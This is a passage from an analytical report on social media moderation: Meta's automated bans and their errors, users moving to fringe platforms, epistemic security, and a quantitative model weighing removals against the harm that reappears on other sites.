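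Neither side is neutral, since Meta ran the tests and is saving money on reviewers, and the employees have watched their colleagues lose their jobs. The employees are probably better placed to notice failures in unusual cases, and Meta is probably better placed to estimate the overall failure rate. An outside audit that reported results separately for each language and rule would settle more of the dispute than further averages.

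### Accounts closed by mistake

Wrongly closing an account can do more harm than wrongly deleting a comment, because some people depend on their accounts for their livelihood. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of wrongly closed accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and allowed no further review.

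Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times stepped in. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

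Meta told the Times that its older automated tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, which appears to conflict with that, unless a person reviewed it and reached the same conclusion. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, so automating customer service also created a new way for people to lose their accounts.

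Some groups suspect that the mistakes are not random. On May 20, 2026, a law firm sent Meta a formal demand on behalf of two digital-rights groups and eleven organizations whose accounts Meta had restricted, most of them Dutch queer venues and cultural groups. They asked Meta to block an account only when a human had established a serious reason, to tell the owner which rule they had broken and whether a person or a machine had decided, and to name someone the owner could contact. *What's beyond the ban?*, by the Amsterdam technology and society institute Waag Futurelab, describes the letter, which relies mainly on the EU's Digital Services Act.

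Meta has since restored many accounts, including some that Wells covered in September in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (2026), but the suspensions continued. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reports that the campaign group Repro Uncensored counted more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in a single week in November. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ organization, started a petition, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026).

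Meta says claims that it enforces its rules based on politics or advocacy are "baseless". A list of suspended LGBTQ+ accounts cannot show bias without a comparable count of other accounts. It also doesn't show whether software made the decisions, which is why the Dutch organizations asked. Software trained to find sexual content could plausibly single out nightclubs and saunas without anyone intending it, but so could a hurried human reviewer.

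### Whether wrongly punished people leave

Neither the Facebook study nor the browser experiment measured whether people leave a platform after a mistaken punishment, or where they go. The Dutch case offers only an anecdote. Caspar Pisters, who runs communications for three of the affected venues, told Waag Futurelab that it took two to three weeks and press coverage to get the accounts back. He still does not know why Meta restricted them.

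The venues stayed with Meta. They considered services such as Mastodon and Pixelfed, which run on independent servers, so no central company could delete the venues' accounts. But Pisters said that too few people use these services, a problem he calls "empty bar syndrome". The venues had built up their audience over many years and could not transfer it to another service. Sex workers interviewed in Berlin similarly told Repro Uncensored that audience and income tied them to the large platforms.

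The venues stayed, but they now choose their words more carefully and hint at events they used to describe. Counting departures or rule-breaking posts would not capture this loss, and the second count might even make it look like an improvement.

People who leave after a mistake do not necessarily end up among extremists. A nightclub that gives up on Instagram has no reason to join Gab, and neither does an English teacher. People who already believed that technology companies were against them are more likely to join, and a wrongful ban that nobody will explain gives them a stronger grievance than a deserved ban would. The software acts so often that there could be many such people, but nobody in these cases has counted them.

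Press stories are also unrepresentative, because they mostly concern people with large followings or organizations behind them, and often end with Meta restoring the account. Someone with 200 followers whose appeal fails may open a new account, move to another platform or give up social media. Meta could study this by applying the Facebook study's method to accounts, comparing people just above and just below the ban threshold and checking how many were still active three months later. To see where the others had gone, researchers would also need a record of their visits to other sites, such as the one the browser extension collected.

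## Does the spread of users across platforms leave people worse informed?

Critics of moderation say it has split the public into separate online audiences that no longer share the same facts. Bans have contributed to that split, but most people who took up new platforms in recent years probably did so for other reasons, and the sites with looser rules remain small.

### Why users spread out

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly asks U.S. adults which platforms they ever use. In August 2026 it also asked where they regularly get news. The table's usage figures for Threads and Bluesky are a year older and come from Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025).

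| Platform | Ever use, 2021 | Ever use, 2026 | Regularly get news there, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 81% | 84% | 34% |
| Facebook | 69% | 70% | 40% |
| Instagram | 40% | 51% | 23% |
| TikTok | 21% | 37% | 20% |
| X (Twitter) | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| Threads | not yet open | 8% (2025) | no figure |
| Bluesky | not yet open | 4% (2025) | 1% |
| Truth Social | not yet open | 4% | 2% |

Pew changed its survey methods in 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 results have a margin of error of almost two points, so small differences mean little. The "ever use" measure also counts people who rarely open an app.

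The largest change is the growth of TikTok and Instagram, which has little to do with bans. TikTok gained about as many American users in five years as Threads, Bluesky and Truth Social have in total. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) compares the splintering of social media to the earlier splintering of traditional news.

Truth Social is the clearest case of a ban leading to a new platform, since Trump opened it after the large platforms removed him. In 2026, 7% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats said they used it. Rumble, a video site popular on the right, is a regular source of news for 2% of adults, while twenty times as many regularly get news from Facebook.

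People also leave platforms in search of stricter rules. Many Twitter (now X) users moved to Mastodon or Bluesky after Elon Musk bought the site in 2022. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) cites these moves as examples of people choosing to leave because a site no longer suits them or shows them too much toxic content. Social Media Today reports that Meta's Threads has gained from the break-up of X's audience. X lost users while its rules were getting looser, so relaxing moderation does not necessarily keep an audience together.

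Facebook has so far kept its users since Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. That year 71% of American adults used it, and 70% did the next. But the comments may have become nastier. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of almost 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress, which found that abuse tripled after the change. Hutchinson adds that hateful comments quadrupled, although the Center's own headline is that violent threats did.

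The Center's before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of Meta's new rules from that of the change of president the same month. An angrier political year would have brought members of Congress more abuse even under the old rules. Still, the looser rules did not visibly draw many new users to Facebook or drive many away.

Governments also push users to other platforms. India blocked TikTok in 2020, so its users there had to go elsewhere. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month after the company defied orders to remove accounts, and Bluesky reported more than two million new users within days. Those Brazilians moved because of the block, not because moderators had removed their accounts or because they wanted looser rules.

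Nobody has worked out how much of this movement each cause explains, but the figures suggest that bans account for a small part of it, mostly on the American right.

### What "worse informed" could mean

The critics' charge concerns the epistemic security of a whole society, not just what one person knows. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it can dependably protect the ways in which its people produce, share, obtain and judge reliable information. It describes four threats: people who interfere with decisions, deliberately or by mistake; more information than people can attend to; insular communities that reject whatever challenges their views; and technology that makes it harder to judge a source. Only the insular communities bear directly on the charge that users have split into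 separate audiences.

Later work ties epistemic security more closely to emergencies. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines it as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in" reliable and trustworthy information. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) had argued that societies need increasing levels of epistemic security because they have to prepare for more serious risks ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk). On this view, people could be as well informed as they were ten years ago and still not be well enough informed for the next pandemic.

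For the effects of moderation, it helps to ask about four abilities:

- whether people can get at reliable sources
- whether opposing groups still use some of the same sources
- whether errors meet with correction
- whether people can coordinate in a crisis

Researchers have measured the use of reliable and shared sources fairly well by counting the news links people post, but none of these studies tested what users know. The evidence on correction is indirect, and the evidence on crises consists of case histories and workshop exercises.

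### Reliable sources

An "echo platform" is an entire site whose users think alike and rarely encounter other opinions, whereas an echo chamber is a like-minded group within a more varied site. To look for echo platforms, Di Martino and colleagues collected 117 million links from posts about American politics in 2020 on four mainstream and five fringe platforms. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to identify "questionable" sources, meaning sites with extreme bias, propaganda, poor sourcing or false stories.

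They also placed each active user between −1 (extreme left) and +1 (extreme right), based on the average slant of the sites the user linked to. The variance of these positions measures how mixed a platform is. If half the users were at −0.4 and half at +0.4, the variance would be 0.16, and if everyone were at +0.6, it would be zero. The last column of the table is the number of links multiplied by the questionable share.

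| Platform | Links | Questionable share | Variance of users' positions | Questionable links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 103 million | 16% | 0.16 | 16.5 million |
| Facebook | 10.7 million | 15% | 0.16 | 1.6 million |
| YouTube | 512,000 | 14% | 0.19 | 72,000 |
| Reddit | 320,000 | 3% | 0.04 | 10,000 |
| Parler | 1.2 million | 63% | 0.06 | 760,000 |
| Scored | 868,000 | 78% | 0.04 | 680,000 |
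| Gab | 453,000 | 65% | 0.06 | 290,000 |
| Voat | 135,000 | 42% | 0.10 | 57,000 |
| BitChute | 107,000 | 22% | 0.17 | 24,000 |

Someone who relied on Gab or Parler for political news would have seen mostly questionable sources. But the four mainstream platforms carried about ten times as many questionable links as the five fringe ones. Users posted about 2 million links to The Gateway Pundit on Twitter, compared with about 165,000 on Parler and 62,000 on Gab, where it was the most-linked site. The gap in readers was probably even wider, because the banned users whom Ali and colleagues tracked to Gab had lost 98% of their followers.

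The counts are rough. The Facebook data cover only public pages, groups and verified profiles, and miss private sharing. More than half of the links on Scored, a Reddit copy that hosts several banned communities, lead to Patriots.win, a forum that grew out of r/The_Donald, so its users were largely linking to their own side's forum. The "questionable" label also covers Fox News, a television channel with a large audience. A platform can therefore score badly because its users link to Fox, which is a different problem from spreading invented stories.

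In a follow-up, *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) compare the 2020 and 2024 elections and add Bluesky and Truth Social. Among links to sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates, 80% of those on Truth Social led to questionable sources in 2024, compared with 30% on X and 3% on Bluesky. The share on X was 18% in 2020.

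Departures from X to Bluesky could have raised that figure even if nobody posted more questionable links. Suppose 100 people each post one link a day and 18 of the links are questionable. If 40 people who post only reliable links leave, 18 of the remaining 60 links are questionable, or 30%. But Pew's surveys show the share of adults using X falling only from 23% to 21% between 2021 and 2024. Unless the people who left had posted far more than average, something else must have contributed, such as Musk's reinstatement of banned accounts or differences in how the researchers obtained the two sets of posts.

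More Americans regularly get news on Facebook than on any other platform. Between the two elections, the share of Facebook links leading to questionable sources fell from 24% to 17%, but those sources' share of all comments, shares and reactions rose from 30% to 35%. In 2024, before Meta relaxed its rules, their share of engagement was about twice their share of links. The 2024 figures come from a different research tool and far fewer links, so the changes between elections are less certain than the imbalance between links and engagement.

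Most people also have sources outside social media. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a survey of 48 countries and territories, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, but only 12% use nothing else. That share has doubled since 2020, and many people in this group are withdrawing from news generally. Losing interest in news may leave more people uninformed than moving to Gab does.

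### Sources that opposing groups share

To compare what people read on different platforms, Di Martino and colleagues used cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of attention that news site i receives on the two platforms. The similarity is 1 if every site receives the same share on both platforms and 0 if no site receives attention on both. If one site receives 80% of attention on the first platform and 20% on the second, and another site receives the reverse, the similarity is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47.

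In 2020, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit all had similarity scores above 0.7 with one another, as did Gab, Parler and Voat. Scores between the two clusters were generally below 0.5. The separation was incomplete, since Fox News and Breitbart were among the ten most-linked sites on both Twitter and Parler. Twitter also received more links than expected from every other platform in the study, so users of fringe platforms were still looking at what people posted there.

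People don't always trust the sources they share. A notable share of the links on Voat led to left-leaning news sites, but almost 90% of those links came from six forums, most of them aligned with the far right or conspiracy theories. Di Martino and colleagues suspect that users posted them as a joke or an insult.

Di Martino and colleagues found that the news sites drawing engagement on X had changed a great deal by 2024. X's similarity to the Twitter of 2020 was 0.48, while Bluesky's was 0.61. The combined political positions of users on X and Bluesky also resembled those on Twitter in 2020, though the researchers compared these only by eye. They interpret these results as platform sorting, in which people move to sites that match their politics, so that groups that used to share one site now occupy two. They say their data cannot show why anyone moved.

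If sorting explains the change, the political leanings of people who stayed should not have changed much. The researchers identified 6,786 people who had posted at least ten times on Twitter in both election years. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, and of those who leaned right, 87.4% still did.

They compared these figures with a simulation in which people's positions changed at random, which predicted that 90.9% of left-leaning and 88.1% of right-leaning users would stay on their side. But the simulation moved each person's average by as much as that person's single links typically differ from one another. An average of ten links fluctuates only about a third as much, and an average of more links fluctuates even less, so the simulation overstates how often people would switch sides by chance. Right-leaning users still switched as often as it predicted, which suggests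 that some really did change what they shared. The result counts against the idea that X pulled its remaining users to the right, although someone who went from mildly to extremely conservative would not show up as having switched.

The sorting may also be confined to people who post about politics. In Pew's 2026 survey, 20% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, so its overall audience remains evenly split between the parties, even if the people who post news links there are less so. The 2024 study drew on some 220,000 accounts that had shared at least one rated news link, a small and unusually political group.

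Di Martino and colleagues have even weaker support for describing Reddit as a left-leaning near-equivalent of the fringe sites, because their Reddit data come from a single forum, r/politics. Reddit also has large conservative communities, including r/Conservative, with 1.3 million members.

### Conservatives on Truth Social and on Reddit

*Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* compares Truth Social with r/Conservative and two smaller conservative forums between February and October 2022, so it shows how two groups with similar politics talk on different platforms. The researchers drew 50,000 posts from each forum and from each of two samples of Truth Social users. They used software to sort the political posts into 37 topics, then grouped the topics by hand into grievance, policy and other.

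The samples were the same size, so each of the five sources would supply about 20% of the posts on a topic if they all discussed it equally often. The Truth Social samples averaged 41% each of the posts on media appearances and events, compared with 6% for each Reddit forum, and 26% of the posts on the congressional committee investigating January 6, compared with 16%. The Reddit forums each averaged more of the posts on abortion (24% against 14%), the economy (24% against 15%) and guns (22% against 17%). The paper concludes that Truth Social works like a megaphone for political leaders, while Reddit has more argument over policy.

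The difference in grievance between Truth Social and Reddit is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Truth Social dominated 6 of the 14 grievance topics (43%) and 2 of the 8 policy topics (25%). Reddit had the larger share of vulgar insults and of attacks on the left, both of which count as grievance. The paper's grouping of topics is also debatable, since it classes complaints about censorship by technology companies as "other" and discussion of primary elections as grievance.

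The odds that a post was toxic were 1.6 to 2.1 times as high in the three Reddit forums as on Truth Social. In the sample built around Trump's followers, however, the average toxicity score rose from about 0.03 to 0.20, roughly the level of r/Conservative, in Truth Social's first weeks. Rudeness is also a poor guide to how well informed a discussion is. Truth Social was politer than the Reddit forums but had less discussion of policy.

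Both audiences reacted to the same events at the same time. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, the share of users posting about abortion more than doubled, with similar increases in all the communities. The FBI's search of Trump's home that August had an even larger effect. Users of a partisan platform still heard about major news, though they may have heard a very different account of it.

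After the researchers removed posts with unusable dates, their two Truth Social samples contained 3,695 people, who had posted more than 100 times each on average. The r/Conservative data contain almost 66,000 people with fewer than eight posts each. The study therefore compares a few thousand very active Truth Social users with a much broader set of Reddit users. Trump's followers are also overrepresented, which would by itself increase the amount of talk about Trump. The researchers did not measure what either group believed.

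### Whether errors meet with correction

The strongest argument against separate platforms is that they leave people worse informed. When people of all views use a site, somebody who knows better can reply to a false claim where readers will see it, but few people have a reason to object on a site where nearly everyone agrees. Di Martino and colleagues argue that moderation may unintentionally make this problem worse by driving banned communities into insulated platforms. They found insulation in data from a single year, which doesn't establish that bans caused it.

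Left-leaning users can be just as insulated. On Bluesky about 7% of rated news links led to right-leaning sources, and these drew significantly less engagement than their number would predict. The 2026 paper measures this with

engagement ratio = share of engagement / share of links

so that a group of sources with 7% of the links and 2% of the likes and replies would have a ratio of 0.29 (the 2% is invented). On every platform except Truth Social, sources near the political centre also tended to get less engagement than expected. Reliable reporting can therefore be present on a mixed platform without getting much attention.

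Mixed platforms do not guarantee useful contact either. Mekacher and colleagues found that people with accounts on both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter, where they could abuse their opponents. Experiments also give little reason to expect that seeing more of the other side makes people better informed. During the 2020 election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that some 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, but polarization and belief in false claims did not measurably change. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the opposing party, and Republicans became more conservative.

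These experiments lasted weeks or a few months, and the volunteers kept using a platform where opposing views were available. Years on a site without them could have a different effect. The experiments also tested exposure to opposing opinions more than exposure to corrections, and a fact-check attached to a false post may do more good than a stream of messages from rival politicians. In the United States, Meta now relies on notes written by users instead of fact-checks. Because this change affects a platform that 70% of adults use, it could matter more for correcting errors than anything that happens on Truth Social, but nobody has compared the two effects.

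### Acting together in a crisis

In an emergency, people have to decide quickly whether to evacuate, withdraw money or believe an official statement. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives two British examples of false information spreading at such a moment. In 2019, WhatsApp rumours that Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. After an attack in Southport in 2024, officials were slow to release information, and false stories about the attacker spread on social media. Riots and calls for violence against Muslims and migrants followed.

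Neither the Metro Bank rumour nor the false stories about Southport depended on a fringe platform. The rumour passed between people who knew one another on a mainstream messaging service, and it was persuasive because the bank's share price really had fallen. In Southport, official reporting was delayed, which left a gap that false stories could fill on any site. These cases show that a public on the same few services can still panic, but they were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they cannot show how often fragmentation makes a crisis worse.

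The rest of the evidence is hypothetical. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre brought together 30 experts to work through four invented crises, including a bank run and a chemical attack that fake videos blame on a minority. The experts mapped how each crisis would spread and where someone could intervene. Such exercises can reveal weak points that nobody had considered, but they don't show how likely a crisis is, and their results depend on who takes part.

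The exercise produced seven priorities:

1. local news
2. media literacy
3. ways to verify where content came from
4. cybersecurity
5. management of AI risks
6. crisis protocols for online platforms
7. better government preparation

None of them involves bringing users back to a single platform. Seger describes withdrawing government communications from X as a narrow or symbolic fix that should not distract from these larger tasks.

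Age may divide audiences in a crisis as much as politics does. In a March 2026 poll about the war in Iran, the Reuters Institute found that Americans under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to call social media and video networks the best way to follow the conflict, while older people were twice as likely to choose television. An official who appeared only on television would miss many young people, regardless of which users the platforms had banned.

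Trust also matters, since people can receive a message and not believe it. In the 48 markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since measurement began in 2015, and in the United States only 25% do. But 45% prefer news that does not take sides, more than twice as many as prefer news that matches their point of view. Common sources therefore have a large potential audience, if people can find ones they trust.

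Having many platforms also offers some protection. If almost everyone depended on one site, its owner could change the rules for all of them, and a technical failure or a hostile government could silence them. In one of the four invented crises, a foreign technology power uses its control over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. Twitter's users experienced a mild form of such dependence in 2022, when a new owner changed how the site worked, but those who disliked the changes could go to Mastodon.

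The disadvantage is that officials must get a warning onto more sites, some of which will not cooperate. A crisis protocol that Facebook and YouTube accept would reach most Americans, but it would have no effect on a platform that refused to join. That platform's users may be the least inclined to believe the warning when it reaches them some other way.

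## How should an automated system weigh removal against its effects elsewhere?

A moderation system that considered its effects on other platforms would sometimes leave up a community that breaks the rules, because closing it would cause more harm elsewhere than it prevented. How often that could be justified depends mainly on how much of the harmful activity continues after the community's members move to another platform, which a short calculation can estimate.

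### When removal backfires

Suppose a platform closes a community and some of its members regroup on another site. Let m be the number of active members on the new site as a share of the old number, a the average posts per member relative to before, and h the average harm per post relative to before. Removal backfires if

m × a × h > 1

If all three equal 1, the community has only changed its address.

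Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that when r/The_Donald moved to its own site, daily active users fell by 65%, posts per user rose by 31%, and the toxic share of posts rose by 42%. These estimates imply that the volume of toxic posts fell by about a third (0.35 × 1.31 × 1.42 = 0.65). With the same increases in posts per user and toxic share, Reddit's action would have increased the volume of toxic posts only if more than 54% of active members had moved.

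The 42% covers only posts that name the community's targets, and members named those targets 44% less often after the move. If the share of posts naming a target also fell by 44%, the number of toxic posts about targets fell to 0.65 × 0.56 = 0.36 of its earlier level. Toxicity in the other posts could have risen or fallen.

The result also depends on the period measured. The 0.65 figure applies to the moment of the move, but activity recovered, and over the full four months members wrote only 10% fewer posts than on Reddit. The rise in toxicity also faded, to an average of roughly 25%. That puts the result for the whole period at about 0.90 × 1.25 = 1.13, slightly above the point of backfire. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because part of the recovery in activity followed the killing of George Floyd, which would have made a forum on Reddit busier too.

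The dataset by Cerulli and colleagues allows a similar estimate for people known to have moved to Voat. It follows 991 regular members of r/fatpeoplehate and 533 of the QAnon forum r/greatawakening who used the same name on both sites. In the three months after their forum was banned, they wrote 65% and 71% fewer messages, respectively, in the matching Voat forum than they had on Reddit in the three months before. Monti and colleagues' figures for the share of toxic messages imply values for h of 1.4 and 1.29. Even with m set to 1, as if every member had moved, the results are 0.49 and 0.37. Both results are somewhat too low, since people selected for posting a lot tend to post less later, and some also posted in other Voat forums.

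The formula ignores members who carry on elsewhere on the old platform. A fuller version is

m × a × h + s > 1

where s is the harm they still do there, as a share of the original harm. When r/Incels moved to its own site, daily posts fell by 55% relative to the trend and toxicity didn't change significantly, which gives 0.45 for the new site. But Reddit let a successor forum, r/Braincels, grow to several times the size of the original. If its members were mostly the same people writing the same things, s alone was well above 1, and the copycat undid more of the ban than the new website did.

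### What the calculation leaves out

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear whether halving a community's activity would be desirable if each user became 10% more toxic. Multiplying activity by toxicity gives 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of the original harm, a clear improvement, but this assumes that harm adds up post by post. One attack planned privately on the new site could do more harm than the thousands of insults that removal prevented. Members who move also lose contact with people who might have argued with them or reported a threat, a loss that toxicity scores don't measure.

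The comparison also leaves out the people a community would have recruited had it stayed, and counting them strengthens the case for removal. A community growing by 5% a month would be 1.8 times its original size after a year, so a new site stuck at 0.65 of the original harm would be doing only 36% of the harm the old one would have done by then. r/The_Donald had stopped growing by 2020, so this matters more for r/Incels, which was growing fast when Reddit banned it.

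If a platform is going to ban a community, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues advise doing it early, before the community has enough members to support its own site.

### Counting the mistakes

The calculation also assumes that every removal hits someone who broke the rules. Let T be the result of the formula, G the harm a rule-breaking account would do if it stayed, C the harm of a wrongful removal, and q the share of removals that are mistakes. Removal does more good than harm on average if

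(1 − q) × (1 − T) × G > q × C

Dividing both sides by q × G gives the largest value of C/G at which removal is still worthwhile. The table shows this limit for a removal after which nobody moves to another platform and for a removal like that of r/The_Donald.

| Share of removals that are mistakes | Limit if nobody moves (T = 0) | Limit if T = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 17 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.2 |
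| 52% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 77% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If 10% of removals are mistakes, which is close to the rate Meta publishes, removal is worthwhile as long as a wrongful removal does less than nine times the harm of a rule-breaking account. If 65% of the harm reappears elsewhere, that limit drops to about three times. The 52% comes from the earlier example of software that classifies almost 99% of posts correctly.

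The last row resembles a real case. According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If this means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, deleting was worthwhile only if each mistake did less than a third as much harm as leaving up a real terrorist post. That is possible, because a recruitment video can do far more damage than the loss of a news clip, but the same error rate would be hard to justify for ordinary insults.

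For single posts, the T = 0 column is the better guide, because few people seem to have left Facebook after its software deleted a comment.

The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that EFF supports, accept automated removal only where confidence in its accuracy is high enough. If removal is weighed against its effects elsewhere, the confidence required depends on the offence and on how easily people can regroup. It also depends on appeals, because losing a post for under an hour harms a user much less than losing an account for three weeks. EFF wants people, not software, to decide appeals promptly.

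### What milder measures achieve

Measures that let people stay on the platform keep m low but leave more of the harm in place. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, used estimates from earlier research to build a simulated platform. The table gives the average effects they assumed.

| Measure | Effect on the post's reach | Author's later harmfulness | Author's later activity |
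|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | none | −10% | none |
| Demotion | −75% | none | none |
| Removal | −100% | −20% | −20% |
| Ban | −100% | not applicable | −100% |

By these estimates, demotion prevents three-quarters of a post's harm without driving any users off the platform, but the author learns nothing from it. Removing the post also improves the author's behaviour, but reduces participation somewhat. Real effects vary more than these estimates suggest. Facebook's deletions, for example, cut rule-breaking by about half in the first week.

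Prompts and labels can have side effects. Cima and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment that asked people to reconsider before posting a toxic tweet. Toxic posting fell overall, although a few people rewrote their tweets to be worse. Labels on disputed posts can lead readers to trust false posts without a label, as though someone had checked them. In another study, labelled tweets drew more engagement than unlabelled ones, partly because people replied to debunk them, which spread the tweets further.

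Studies summarized in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* found that quarantines reduce the number of newcomers but don't significantly change how existing members talk. Cerulli and colleagues counted how many regular members kept posting in each community. The percentages below compare the three months after each measure with the three months before.

| Community | Measure | Fall in regular members posting | Fall in their messages |
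|---|---|---|---|
| r/Braincels | Quarantine, 2018 | 68% | 65% |
| r/TheRedPill | Quarantine, 2018 | 44% | 67% |
| r/The_Donald | Quarantine, 2019 | 24% | 21% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | Quarantine, 2019 | 26% | 31% |
| r/GenZedong | Quarantine, 2022 | 41% | 83% |
| r/goblin | Quarantine, 2023 | 34% | 57% |
| r/Ask_Reddit | Removal of individual posts, 2022 | 20% | 37% |
| r/science | Removal of individual posts, 2022 | 25% | 52% |

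The last two rows are a rough baseline. Routine removals can hardly have driven away a fifth of r/Ask_Reddit's 274,000 regulars, so much of that loss must be ordinary turnover. By this standard, the quarantines of r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse drove few people away, while those of r/Braincels and r/GenZedong probably drove away many. The data do not show where they went.

A platform can't assume that a quarantine makes a community more civil, because the evidence on tone is contradictory. Cima and colleagues cite research by Amaury Trujillo and Stefano Cresci as finding that activity and toxicity fell on r/The_Donald after its quarantine and later restriction, but that members shared more polarized and less factual news. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (Tessa, Cima and colleagues, 2024) describes the same line of research as finding a strong long-term increase in toxicity and no particular change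 in political slant.

*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* summarizes research on temporary suspensions, which found that a suspension's length and the user's status both affect whether the user breaks the rules again. The comparison of temporary and permanent bans on influencers was too imprecise to show which works better.

*Beyond Trial-and-Error* reports a growing consensus in favour of starting with mild measures and becoming stricter when necessary. That makes sense for individuals, most of whom respond to a warning or a deleted comment. It worked badly for r/The_Donald, whose moderators used the months between the quarantine and the restriction to prepare their own site. An organized community can take each mild measure as a warning of stricter ones and use the time to prepare.

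### Predicting who will leave or turn hostile

If platforms could predict how people would react to a moderation measure, they could choose measures accordingly. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* tests such predictions on 16,540 people affected by Reddit's Great Ban of 2020. The researchers calculated 142 characteristics of each person's earlier posts, such as how often the person posted, how toxic the posts were and which communities they appeared in. They then trained software to predict who would post nothing on Reddit in the following seven months, as 14.9% did.

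The best model classified 91.4% of people correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that predicted that everyone would stay would be right about 85% of the time. More informative are its precision, the share of predicted leavers who really left (0.658), and its recall, the share of real leavers it identified (0.736). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × 0.658 × 0.736 / (0.658 + 0.736) = 0.695

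Out of 1,000 people, about 149 would leave. The model would flag about 167 people, of whom about 110 would leave. Its F1 score of 0.695 may be a lucky result, because repeated tests on the training data gave a lower score, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.61.

A platform would want to use such a model on communities it hasn't banned yet. When the researchers trained it on 14 communities and tested it on the one left out, the average F1 score fell to 0.41 and the share of correct predictions to 78%. They consider this encouraging, but the model did very poorly on some communities. For r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest, it was right about only 37% of people, although about nine in ten stayed. For two smaller communities, it identified none of the people who left. Among separate models for people with different levels of activity, the one for the busiest fifth also did badly, with an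 F1 score of 0.34. Busy members matter most, since a few of them did much to build up the QAnon forum on Voat.

The most useful predictor was whether people had already been posting less outside the banned communities. The model may therefore mostly identify people who were losing interest in Reddit and would have left anyway. It also doesn't show where people went, since someone who gave up social media and someone who joined Gab both count as having left.

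*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* covers hostility as well as activity, using 753 characteristics of 16,522 people affected by the same ban. The researchers sorted people into five classes, from a large decrease in toxicity to a large increase, and trained models to estimate what share of a group would fall into each. From such a forecast, Reddit could learn that perhaps one in ten members of a community would become much ruder, but not which ones. People's toxicity before the ban was by far the best predictor of how their toxicity would change. Changes in the variety of communities people used were the hardest to predict.

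Cerulli and colleagues' dataset should allow better tests, since it holds nearly 39 million messages by 339,125 people. But only two of its 25 entries follow people off Reddit, and both include only people who moved. r/greatawakening is the only community for which researchers can also see what members did elsewhere on Reddit. Until there are more cases like it, researchers can't train a model to distinguish people who will go to a fringe site from those who will just leave.

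### Objections to counting effects elsewhere

A platform cannot see most of what happens on other sites. It could estimate the effects of a removal from past bans, or buy browsing records like those researchers used after Parler went offline. But even for r/The_Donald, where researchers had nearly every public post from both sites, the result ranges from 0.36 to 1.13 depending on which posts and weeks they count. An estimate made before a removal would be much rougher. Such an estimate could support a general policy, such as closing copycat communities quickly, but not a decision about one person.

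Experiments can reduce the uncertainty about a platform's own users. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a Reddit study in which chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments. It compares how much participants and a control group posted, and how toxic they were, in the four weeks before and after moderators removed a comment. Such an experiment can show whether a milder measure improves behaviour without driving people away, but it would need a record of visits to other sites to show where people went if they left.

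Groups could also exploit a system that counted harm elsewhere as a reason against removal. r/The_Donald had a working site that its moderators promoted, which made a large move more likely. That preparation would have counted against removing it, while a disorganized community that behaved no worse would have lost its forum. Other groups would learn to set up a backup site and threaten to leave. Talk about moving is a poor guide to how many people move, so platforms would often give in to empty threats.

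Platforms have a financial reason to accept such threats. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* argues for predicting departures partly because platforms lose revenue when users leave, and notes that followers of influential users may leave with them. A company could therefore spare its most popular rule-breakers for commercial reasons and claim to be protecting the wider internet.

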